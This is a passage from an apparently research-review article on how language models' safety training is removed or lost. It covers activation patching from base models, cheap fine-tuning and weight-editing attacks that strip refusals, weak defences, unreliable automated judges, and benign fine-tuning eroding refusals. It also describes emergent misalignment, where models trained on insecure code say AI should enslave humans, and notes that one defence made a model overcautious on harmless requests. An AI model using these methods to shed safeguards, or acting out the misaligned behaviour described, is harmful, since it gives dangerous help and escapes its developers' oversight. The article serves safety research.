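Several controls show that the base model's activations cause the reversal. Random noise of the same size barely affected refusals, while activations from unrelated text produced gibberish. The replacement also had to continue during the reply. When Sharma and Trivedi replaced only the activations for the request, Llama-2-7B refused at every depth. The model computes the first token of the reply from the same activations in both cases, so the difference must come from later tokens, and safety in that model can't depend on the first token alone.

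### Why the halfway point is not a location

Sharma and Trivedi warn that "Inertia is not localization". A reversal at 31% of depth could mean that safety training made its important changes in the first 31% of the layers. It could also mean that safety training changed later layers too, but those layers can't overcome the base model's activations.

To distinguish these possibilities, they joined the aligned model's early layers to the base model's later ones. If the early layers contain the whole change, they should make the base model refuse. This happened at about the same depth as the reversal in Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu-3-8B, and slightly deeper in Llama-2-7B. By this test, refusal was roughly localised, but sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) was not, because in Llama-2-7B and Tülu-3-8B the early layers never brought it to the aligned model's level.

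Even for refusal, the change was spread over many layers. Replacing any four consecutive layers of Llama-2-7B with the corresponding layers of its base model hardly affected refusals, although replacing some groups of eight did. In the other two models, even replacing eight did not remove refusals.

The training method also affected the depth. Sharma and Trivedi used the same data to teach two base models to refuse, changing either all the weights or only a LoRA add-on. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, refusals lasted 10 to 19 layers deeper when training changed all the weights. Using 20,000 examples instead of 1,000 made no consistent difference.

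Representational inertia suggests that inverse alignment wouldn't have to rebuild the whole base model. Restoring base-like activations partway through could be enough, since the later layers can still use them. But the experiment supplies those activations from outside and doesn't test whether fine-tuning restores them. Guo and colleagues found the damage from benign fine-tuning mainly in the last layers, so a model may lose its refusals while keeping the changes that safety training made in earlier layers.

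Sharma and Trivedi recovered biological knowledge from models that had undergone unlearning by adding activations from the original model. When they shuffled the answer options shown to the original model but not those shown to the unlearned one, the combined model chose the letter that was correct in the shuffled version, so the answer had come from the original model. Similarly, harmful answers from a combined model don't prove that the aligned model still had everything needed to produce them.

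### Repairing models and training against the reversal

The same intervention can remove harmful changes. Sharma and Trivedi tested two models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Replacing their activations with those from the clean versions reduced misaligned answers almost to zero from about 40% of depth onwards. At one layer of the larger model, misalignment fell from 35.6% to 5.0%, but the quality of its medical advice rose only to 58.3 out of 100, compared with 81.9 for the clean model, so some of the narrow training remained. Removing two backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt, required replacing activations beyond half the depth.

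Sharma and Trivedi then trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse even when it received the base model's activations. With those activations swapped in, its refusal rate on harmful requests it hadn't seen in training rose from 54.8% to 95.4%. These were plain harmful requests, and the attack consisted of replacing activations, though the researchers call them held-out jailbreaks in their introduction. On 26 actual jailbreak techniques, the refusal rate rose from 51.0% to 74.6%.

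Ordinary refusal training on the same requests reached 60.6% under the intervention, so the special training clearly made a difference there. Against the actual jailbreaks, ordinary training reached 68.5%, and its results varied by about seven points between runs, so most of the gain against jailbreaks may have come from extra practice at refusing. The special training also made the model overcautious, as it answered 77.1% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, down from 87.6%.

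The 95.4% figure applies when the replacement covers only the request and the first ten tokens of the reply. When the replacement continued throughout the reply, the training raised refusals from 35.3% to 65.1%, and in Llama-2-7B from 1.9% to 3.1%. The training helped the models recover once their own activations returned, but did much less while the base model's activations remained. These tests changed prompts and activations, not weights, so they don't show whether the training would make refusals harder to remove by fine-tuning.

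## How easily is safety training removed on purpose?

Deliberately removing a model's safety training is cheap, and it worked on all 21 open-weight models in the broadest comparison so far. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of models with up to 70 billion weights for less than $200, and the largest then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that very little training data was enough to remove the safeguards of 15 newer models.

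Fine-tuning can also override the safeguards of closed models. Stanford HAI, a university institute, describes a test in which $0.20 of fine-tuning through OpenAI's own interface overrode many of them. But the provider of a closed model can inspect the fine-tuned version and refuse to run it, which nobody can do for downloaded weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists 13 categories of harm for which the company tests each customer's model before allowing its use. Such checks miss some harmful fine-tuning jobs. An automated auditor described in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) caught 56.2% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. If one job in a thousand were harmful, only about 5% of the auditor's alarms would be correct.

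These demonstrations used different models, tests and standards of success, so it is hard to tell from them whether safety training is harder to remove from some models than from others, or what an altered model can still do.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to allow such comparisons. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights each. Some were base models and others had gone through post-training, meaning all training after pre-training, including any safety training. Five were versions of the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks.

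Six of the nine kinds of tampering train the model on harmful examples, and two train it on harmless text. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and interferes with the model's internal representations while it runs. An attacker can adjust a failed attempt and try again, so Hossain and colleagues ran 40 variations of each kind of training on each model. They kept the variation with the highest harm score, provided that the model's score on MMLU-Pro, the test of general knowledge and reasoning, had fallen by no more than a tenth. The harm score is Souly and colleagues' graded score, which runs from 0 to 1.

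Every model reached a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The six kinds of harmful training averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across all the models, so the result doesn't depend on a single technique. Interfering with the representations had a milder effect on the models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Harmless text also raised the scores, but by less.

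The worst-case figure somewhat overstates how well tampering works. It comes from the best of more than 300 attempts, and the same test was used to pick that attempt and to report its score, so part of the score is luck. But luck can't explain much of it, because the average scores are nearly as high.

A high harmfulness score after tampering can also reflect how harmful the model already was, as well as any safety it lost. The chat version of Mistral-7B scored 0.90 in the worst case after tampering, but it had already scored 0.64 before.

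### Why limit the loss of ability?

Without a limit, the search would pick whatever variation produced the highest harm score, even if it wrecked the model. When only the harm score counted, one kind of tampering reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Guessing would give about 10%, since each question has ten options.

A model in that state can still get a high harm score, because the score depends on how detailed and confident its replies are, not on whether the instructions would work. Raising the permitted loss of ability from a tenth to a fifth increased the harm scores, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Removing the limit often produced the highest scores, along with the largest losses of ability. The finding that every model exceeded 0.74 comes from the stricter test, with the one-tenth limit.

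The limit is not very precise, because Hossain and colleagues used 560 of the MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that answers 45% correctly, the sampling error is about two percentage points and the permitted loss is 4.5 points, so some variations will have passed or failed by chance.

General knowledge is also an imperfect stand-in for other abilities. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least a tenth, scores on instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding usually did too (in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test). But changes in MMLU-Pro scores were unrelated to changes in scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. So a tampered model that stays within the limit may have lost much of its skill in biology or none of it, and biology is one of the fields where misuse would matter most.

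### Does post-training leave any protection behind?

If safety training left a lasting protection, a tampered chat model should end up less harmful than a tampered base model. In Qwen3 it did, but in Llama 3 the chat models ended up more harmful. These are the average harm scores after malicious tampering, as graded by the second of two automated judges that Hossain and colleagues used:

| Family | Weights | Base model | Post-trained model |
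|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The first judge scored refusals and answer quality separately, which helps explain the difference. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B still refused 15% of requests, compared with 9% for its base model, and its answers were slightly less specific and convincing. Putting these averages into the scoring formula suggests that refusals account for roughly 60% of the gap between the two models.

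The two Llama models with 8 billion weights both refused 10% of the time, but the chat model gave slightly better answers. At 1 billion weights, the chat model refused less often than the base model (12% against 20%) and gave more specific answers. Post-training had taught the Llama chat models to follow instructions well, and the tampering removed most of their refusals but not that skill.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that Qwen's safety training is sturdier. Its details are not public, post-training covers far more than safety, and Qwen's advantage is small at 8 billion weights. A model can also appear to resist because its answers are weak. The smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 with the first judge and the 8-billion-weight model scored 0.84, although their refusal rates were almost the same, at 12% and 10%.

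These comparisons also suggest that tampering doesn't return a model to its base state. Hossain and colleagues read ten replies from each of several models before and after one kind of tampering. The untampered base version of Llama-3-8B answered three of the ten requests directly and only continued the text of six others. The tampered chat version answered all ten. Ten replies are a small sample, but the tampered model behaved like a helpful assistant without refusals, not like the base model. The results are therefore better evidence of unalignment than of inverse alignment in the strict sense.

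### Larger models and defended models

Larger models were no harder to alter than smaller ones in the few tests that Hossain and colleagues ran on them. Under one kind of harmful training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. A second kind, tried only on the Qwen models, gave 0.88 and 0.89. Two large models and two kinds of tampering are too few to establish a trend.

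Most of the defences failed too. Of the five specially trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, four refused between 9% and 13% of harmful requests after tampering, about the same as the undefended model. The fifth, which used the TAR method, refused 38%, and its worst-case score was 0.12 lower. But TAR had badly damaged the model before any tampering. Its MMLU-Pro score was 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most of it was real.

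Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, using the settings the original papers recommend. Four defences left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 10%, yet the average harm score after tampering was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

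Several of these methods were designed to resist weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues also tuned two of them against a much weaker form of tampering. In the best case, on Qwen3-8B, the harm score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength tampering, the same two defences never brought the score below 0.82.

### What removal does to the rest of the model

Two altered models can refuse equally rarely but differ greatly in what they can do. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) compared two ways of removing safety training from six models with 4 to 14 billion weights. One was to train the model further on data that included some harmful examples. The other was to edit the weights directly, targeting the direction in the activations that refusals depend on. Three of the models were ordinary chat models, and three were reasoning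 models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| Measure | Original | After further training | After direct edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 74% | 31% | 32% |
| Succeeds in jailbreaking another model | 56% | 53% | 67% |
| Gives help with cyberattack requests | 82% | 87% | 92% |
| Makes factual errors when summarising | 34% | 76% | 33% |
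| Follows precise instructions | 66% | 36% | 67% |
| Answers general knowledge questions correctly | 69% | 61% | 67% |

Retraining and editing both cut refusals by more than half. But compared with the originals, the retrained models made more than twice as many factual errors in their summaries and did worse in half of the jailbreaking tests. The edited models kept nearly all their ordinary abilities and improved at every harmful task. Judged by refusal rates alone, the two groups would seem equally dangerous.

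Halloran concludes that directly editing a model is a more dangerous way to remove its safety training than retraining it. That is true of these twelve altered models but may not be true of retraining in general, because Halloran used the same training setup for every model and did not search for a setup that preserved their abilities. Hossain and colleagues did search, and they found very harmful retrained models that had lost no more than a tenth of their MMLU-Pro score.

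The cyberattack results are also hard to interpret. The original Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of the requests in the refusal test but helped with 98% of the cyberattack requests. Removing its safety training could barely raise the second figure, so the cyberattack test can't show what that model's training had been preventing.

After the edit, Halloran trained the models further on ordinary instructions. All six then refused more often and were substantially less successful at jailbreaking other models, although only three gave less help with cyberattacks and the rest gave more. The increase in refusals is surprising because benign fine-tuning usually makes an aligned model refuse less. The edit may have suppressed refusals without erasing what the models had learned about when to refuse.

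### Willingness and dangerous ability

A model that never refuses can still help only with what it is able to do. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a copy to stop refusing, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed intact. They then trained it further, also before the release, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

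Even so, the resulting model was weaker overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three, though the two scored about the same on four biology tests run with an outside organisation, SecureBio. It was also much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

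Refusals can completely hide a model's ability. On one of the biology tests, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered copy scored higher than the human experts.

OpenAI was assessing its own product, and these are results for one model from 2025. They give no reason to expect the same of a more capable model. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, estimated how the danger grows with size. They multiplied two numbers:

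effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that the model answers correctly, and compliance is the share of dangerous requests it agrees to answer. Suppose a small model has 40% accuracy, a large one has 80%, and both comply with 5% of requests. Their scores, accuracy times compliance, are 0.02 and 0.04. If removing safety training raises compliance to 95% in both, the scores become 0.38 and 0.76. Compliance rises equally in both models, but the added danger is twice as great in the large one.

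Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights. Without safeguards, the product grew considerably with model size, mostly because larger models contained more knowledge. So although small and large models have similar harm scores in TamperBench, the altered models may differ greatly in what they could help someone do.

The formula is crude. A model that never refuses and guesses at random on four-option questions would score 0.25. Choosing the right answer from a list is also much easier than guiding somebody through months of laboratory work.

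### How far can the judges be trusted?

Most of these harm scores come from other language models acting as judges, and they make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels for more than 6,000 replies to jailbreak attempts. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance.

The replies behind that poor result were unusually difficult. People labelled only those that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that judges recognise easily. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that judges are very good at telling refusals from unsafe answers. Their main weakness is a tendency to overrate vague agreement, such as a reply that promises a step-by-step guide but doesn't provide one.

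A simple correction is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. If a judge flags 80% of replies and is right about 60% of those, the corrected rate is 48%. The corrected rate still leaves out harmful replies that the judge missed. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the correction changed the attacks' ranking as well as their scores. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate, because it made many attempts and so collected many false alarms.

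TamperBench also uses a judge to guide its search, so its worst-case scores may contain some of the same error. The effect is probably smaller, because each score is an average over a list of requests, and one misjudged reply can't turn a failure into a success. Tampered models also tend to answer plainly, without the garbled text that some jailbreaks produce. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* didn't include tampered models, so nobody has measured how much better the judges do on them.

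The reliability of LLM judges also depends on the type of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that judges were more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on bad advice in regulated fields such as finance, and that different judges often disagreed about the same reply. A score averaged over many kinds of request can hide these differences.

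Hossain and colleagues scored their models with two judges, and the choice of judge affected the scores. After malicious tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 with the first judge and 0.76 with the second, while Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and 0.62. The main patterns held under both judges, including the contrast between Llama 3 and Qwen3. But the second judge was trained on scores produced by the first judge's method, so the two may share errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The large fall in refusals is the most reliable finding, because judges identify refusals best. Relevant experts would have to grade a sample of the remaining answers to establish how harmful they are.

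## How is safety training lost by accident, and is it the same process?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove most of a model's refusals, sometimes nearly as many as deliberate retraining does. After either kind of training, the model's activations still differ between harmful and harmless requests. Both kinds therefore probably disrupt the same final step, so that recognising harm no longer leads to a refusal. Emergent misalignment is a different failure, because the affected models mostly still refuse harmful requests.

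### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

In October 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* showed that harmless fine-tuning could weaken safeguards. The researchers fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B, on public datasets of everyday instructions and helpful replies. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harm. One pass through the Alpaca dataset raised the share of replies rated 5 from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on 100 harmful examples instead raised it to 91.8% and 80.0%.

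The paper describes a developer who turns a model into a study assistant for high school students and trusts its original safety training without checking how much of it is left. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, two possible causes of the loss. The model may forget its safety training, or learning to be more helpful may make it less likely to refuse.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. The 18 runs that adjusted every weight did the most damage. The two models in those runs answered 1% and 3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and between 41% and 84% after. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment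 in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar weakness in language models that process sound.

### A hundred harmless examples

Guo and colleagues tested how little harmless data it takes. They started with the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and made two further versions of each, with extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. Then they fine-tuned all six on harmless instructions from Alpaca, either adjusting every weight or training only a LoRA add-on. These are the percentages of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, averaged over two runs:

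| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama | 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama | 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen | none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen | 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
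| Qwen | 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

When the training adjusted every weight, 100 harmless examples led to harmful answers to between 59.6% and 85.7% of the requests. A second dataset gave similar results. So did a Llama model whose extra safety training had used preferences, with harmful answers rising from 0% to 67%. LoRA did far less damage with little data, but the damage grew as the amount of data increased.

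Safety didn't steadily rise or fall with more safety training. In both models and on both datasets, the version trained on 256 extra examples ended up less safe than the released model, while the version trained on 10,000 ended up safer than the one trained on 256. If rebound worked here as Ji and colleagues describe it, the version with the most safety training should have lost it fastest.

One further result looks like inverse alignment. On the StrongREJECT requests of Souly and colleagues, the released model avoided harmful answers 45% of the time, and the version trained on 10,000 extra safety examples did so 90% of the time. Training that version on 100 harmless examples, one hundredth as many, brought the figure back down to 47%. But on the main test, the same treatment raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to about 60% or more, far above the released models' 6% or 7%. Whether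 a model has returned to its earlier behaviour can therefore depend on the test used.

Guo and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of ability as mild, which fits Qwen better than Llama. After 100 examples with all weights adjusted, the released Qwen model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 74% to 70%, while Llama's fell from 69% to 55%. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had lost much of its general ability as well as its safety training. With LoRA, no version lost four points or more.

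### Does a quick repair show that nothing was erased?

In both model families, after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. Guo and colleagues infer that fine-tuning had broken the link between the models' safety knowledge and refusal without erasing the knowledge itself. To support this, they started the damaged models' replies with an apology, which changes no weights, and harmful answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

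Their conclusion may be right, but these two results don't establish it. A few examples can also teach refusals to a model that never had safety training, as the 13 refusals in LIMA suggest, and starting the reply with an apology works on base models too. A better test would give the same ten examples to a base model and measure how much smaller the effect is. Guo and colleagues also report no test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, even though a model that refuses everything would score a perfect 0%. The repair mostly preserved general abilities, but two of the eight repaired versions lost 11 and 13 points on a reading comprehension test.

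The study of 138 fine-tuned versions provides more direct evidence. Its probe, trained on the aligned model, could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones where refusals had weakened. To see how well, the researchers measured how far apart the probe's scores for the two groups lay:

$$d'=\frac{\text{mean score of harmful requests}-\text{mean score of harmless requests}}{\text{spread of the scores}}$$

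If d′ was 10 in the aligned model and 3.8 after fine-tuning, the model kept 38% of the separation. The researchers took this measurement at two points in the text, the last token of the user's request and the last token before the model's reply:

| Where the probe reads | Models that kept their refusals | Models with weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|
| end of the request | 101% | 103% |
| just before the reply | 87% | 38% |

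The percentages are medians. At the end of the request, every model kept at least 97% of the separation, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests. Just before the reply, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, and those that the model went on to answer had moved furthest. The pattern was similar but less clear on requests from other sources, where the models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the reply.

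Forgetting what is harmful therefore can't explain most of the loss of refusals. But a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, and the information that survived may come from pre-training. Nobody has yet shown how much of what safety training added remains.

### Which harmless data do the damage?

The kind of task a model is fine-tuned on roughly predicts how much of its safety training it loses. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* describes training seven models with LoRA, three times on each dataset. Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened refusals in all 21 runs, another general set in 18, and a set of coding instructions in 15. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged, but the mathematics problems raised the rate of harmful answers in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points.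 Chance also matters, since runs that differed only in their random seed typically ended about 5 points apart, and in one case 26.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored individual training examples by how much they risk weakening a model's safety. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on preference data favouring safe ones. The change in weights from the original to each copy defined a harmful direction and a safe direction. When they fine-tuned the original on harmless data, its weights moved steadily along the harmful direction and hardly at all along the safe one. An example gets a high risk score if training on it would move the weights more along the harmful direction than along the safe one.

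To test the score, they ranked a dataset of everyday instructions, drew five groups of 1,000 examples from different parts of the ranking and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. These are the percentages of harmful requests that the models then answered:

| Model | Riskiest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
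| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Across all models, datasets and versions of the score, damage fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 cases. Scores from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also ranked the groups correctly for the 32-billion-parameter model, so a company could check its data on a small model before training a large one.

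Some of the riskiest examples may not be entirely harmless. Wang and colleagues also ranked the data with a model that rated how unsafe each example looked. For Qwen3-8B, the group rated riskiest led to 59.8% harmful answers, although the rating model ranked the other groups poorly. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that moderation tools flag examples in some supposedly harmless datasets.

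Choosing data that looks safe doesn't always protect a model. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples that, by two existing measures, conflicted least with safety. Training Llama on them still led to harmful answers in 53% to 71% of cases, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Stronger training may explain why these examples did more damage than the nearly harmless "safest" groups above, since Guo and colleagues adjusted every weight and the experiments above used LoRA. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* had already found that training in larger steps or smaller batches usually did more damage with the same data.

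People can also choose harmless-looking data with the intention of weakening a model, so the data alone do not reveal the purpose.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of flawed answer can make it behave badly in general without removing its refusals. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to a set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

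The broad misbehaviour didn't appear when the users in the training data asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Models that the researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests did so but otherwise behaved normally. The insecure-code models typically refused openly harmful requests, yet misbehaved elsewhere.

A base model, which has no safety training to lose, can also become misaligned when trained on insecure code. Betley and colleagues trained a base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers at an even higher rate than the chat version. Training it on secure code had no such effect. The exact rates are uncertain because the base model replied to everything with code, which made it hard to separate misaligned answers from insecure programs. But the contrast between secure and insecure code shows that the new data caused the misbehaviour,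 which a return to the base model can't explain.

Changing the pre-training doesn't prevent it either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models, one of which had extra pre-training on text that favoured aligned behaviour. That model started out better behaved, but narrow training on bad advice made all four misaligned, with comparably extreme answers. If the narrow training had simply returned the models to their pre-trained behaviour, the one with extra pre-training should have stayed better behaved than the others. Pre-training may still influence the outcome. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports some signs of a positive correlation between misaligned models' scores and those of the pre-trained models, though the scores usually differ.

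Models vary widely in how susceptible they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is the share of the possible increase that occurred:

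$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

A rise from 20% to 60% gives a score of 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of Ministral's score may reflect a loss of ability, and Qwen3.8's may be low because LoRA reached too little of its unusual architecture to change its behaviour. No model's average refusal rate changed by more than about six percentage points, so a loss of refusals can't account for the large scores. Training on the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect.

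Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early would help prevent emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and reports that early stopping usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues doubt that this is a general solution, because their model was still improving at its task after misalignment had begun to rise. Early stopping may work when a model learns most of the task before the misbehaviour starts, which seems to vary between models.

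A model can also become misaligned by training on a misaligned model's output. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make a model misaligned. Developers often train on text that other models wrote, as with Olmo 3's preference pairs, so they could make a model misaligned this way without seeing anything wrong in the data.

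### Deliberate and accidental loss compared

The best evidence on undoing and then restoring safety training comes from *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. Its researchers deliberately removed the safety training of four chat models with six training methods, then tried to restore it in two of them. The table sets some of their results, and the 2023 results for harmful data, beside what Guo and colleagues found for harmless data:

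| | Deliberate | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 to a few hundred examples, usually harmful | 100 or more ordinary examples |
| Harmful answers afterwards | 50% to 92% in the 2023 tests | 0% to 86% |
| Selection | can keep the most harmful of many attempts | keeps whatever does the job best |
| General ability | average score of 75 before, 69 to 76 after | down by less than 4 points with LoRA, by up to 41 with all weights adjusted |
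| Repair | partial, sometimes at a cost in ability | complete with 10 to 50 examples, but without a test for overcaution |

The size of the effect no longer clearly separates accidental from deliberate loss of safety training. In 2023, harmless data did much less damage than harmful data, but the worst accidental results of 2026 fall within the range of the deliberate ones. Accidental results are still far more variable, and many training runs on harmless data do no damage.

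Selection accounts for part of that difference. Suppose one run in twenty badly weakens a model's safety training. A company that trains once has a 5% chance of such a result. Someone who trains 40 times and keeps the most harmful version, as Hossain and colleagues did, has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Companies also select among versions, but for performance on their task, and they would probably notice and discard a model that had lost 41 points of general knowledge. The accidentally weakened models that reach customers are therefore more likely to be ones that refuse less but otherwise work normally.

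Safety training looks easier to repair after accidental loss than after deliberate removal, but the studies aren't directly comparable. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, the best repair method for Llama-3.1-8B was a form of preference training. It cut unsafe answers by 37 to 76 percentage points after four of the six removal methods and had no effect after the other two. It also lowered general ability by 4 to 12 points. Guo and colleagues used different repair data and a different test, so the gap may have little to do with how the damage arose.

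The 2023 paper offers a closer comparison, although it concerns prevention. It tested mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the data contained 100 harmful examples, adding 100 safety examples reduced harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. When the data was Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, adding 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples reduced them from 31.8% to between 20% and 22%. The final rates were about the same, so the accidental damage wasn't easier to prevent.

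Giving a model more safety training when it hasn't lost the original training can make it less safe. Gemma-2-9B had kept its safety training under five of the six removal methods. When the researchers gave those versions more safety training, some repair methods raised unsafe answers by up to 40 points. They also removed and restored Llama's safety training five times. Both steps became less effective over the rounds, and the model's general ability declined a little. Huang and colleagues instead observed faster relearning, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why the results differ.

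### One mechanism or several?

*Safety Offset Learning* makes the most direct case for a shared mechanism. It argues that harmful and harmless fine-tuning can teach a model the same shift from refusing to complying. Harmless fine-tuning teaches this shift on harmless requests, but it can carry over to harmful ones.

Evidence from the models' internals supports this. One study cited in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* found that deliberate training on harmful answers also left the signal of harm at the end of the request nearly unchanged. Another found that, after such training, a probe from the aligned model, applied just before the reply, still mostly ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, but its old cut-off no longer separated them. Both kinds of training therefore seem to preserve the model's recognition of harm but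 change what follows from it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that one mechanism produces harmful answers of every type. If so, different kinds of training could all release that mechanism.

The drift of the weights towards the harmful copy is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained the harmful copy to reproduce example answers, which is also how harmless fine-tuning works, but they made the safe copy by preference training. Some of the drift may therefore reflect the training method rather than the harm. A third copy, trained to reproduce safe answers, would help to separate the two. The risk scores do predict damage, so the harmful direction must contain some information about safety, but this doesn't show that the whole drift is towards harm.

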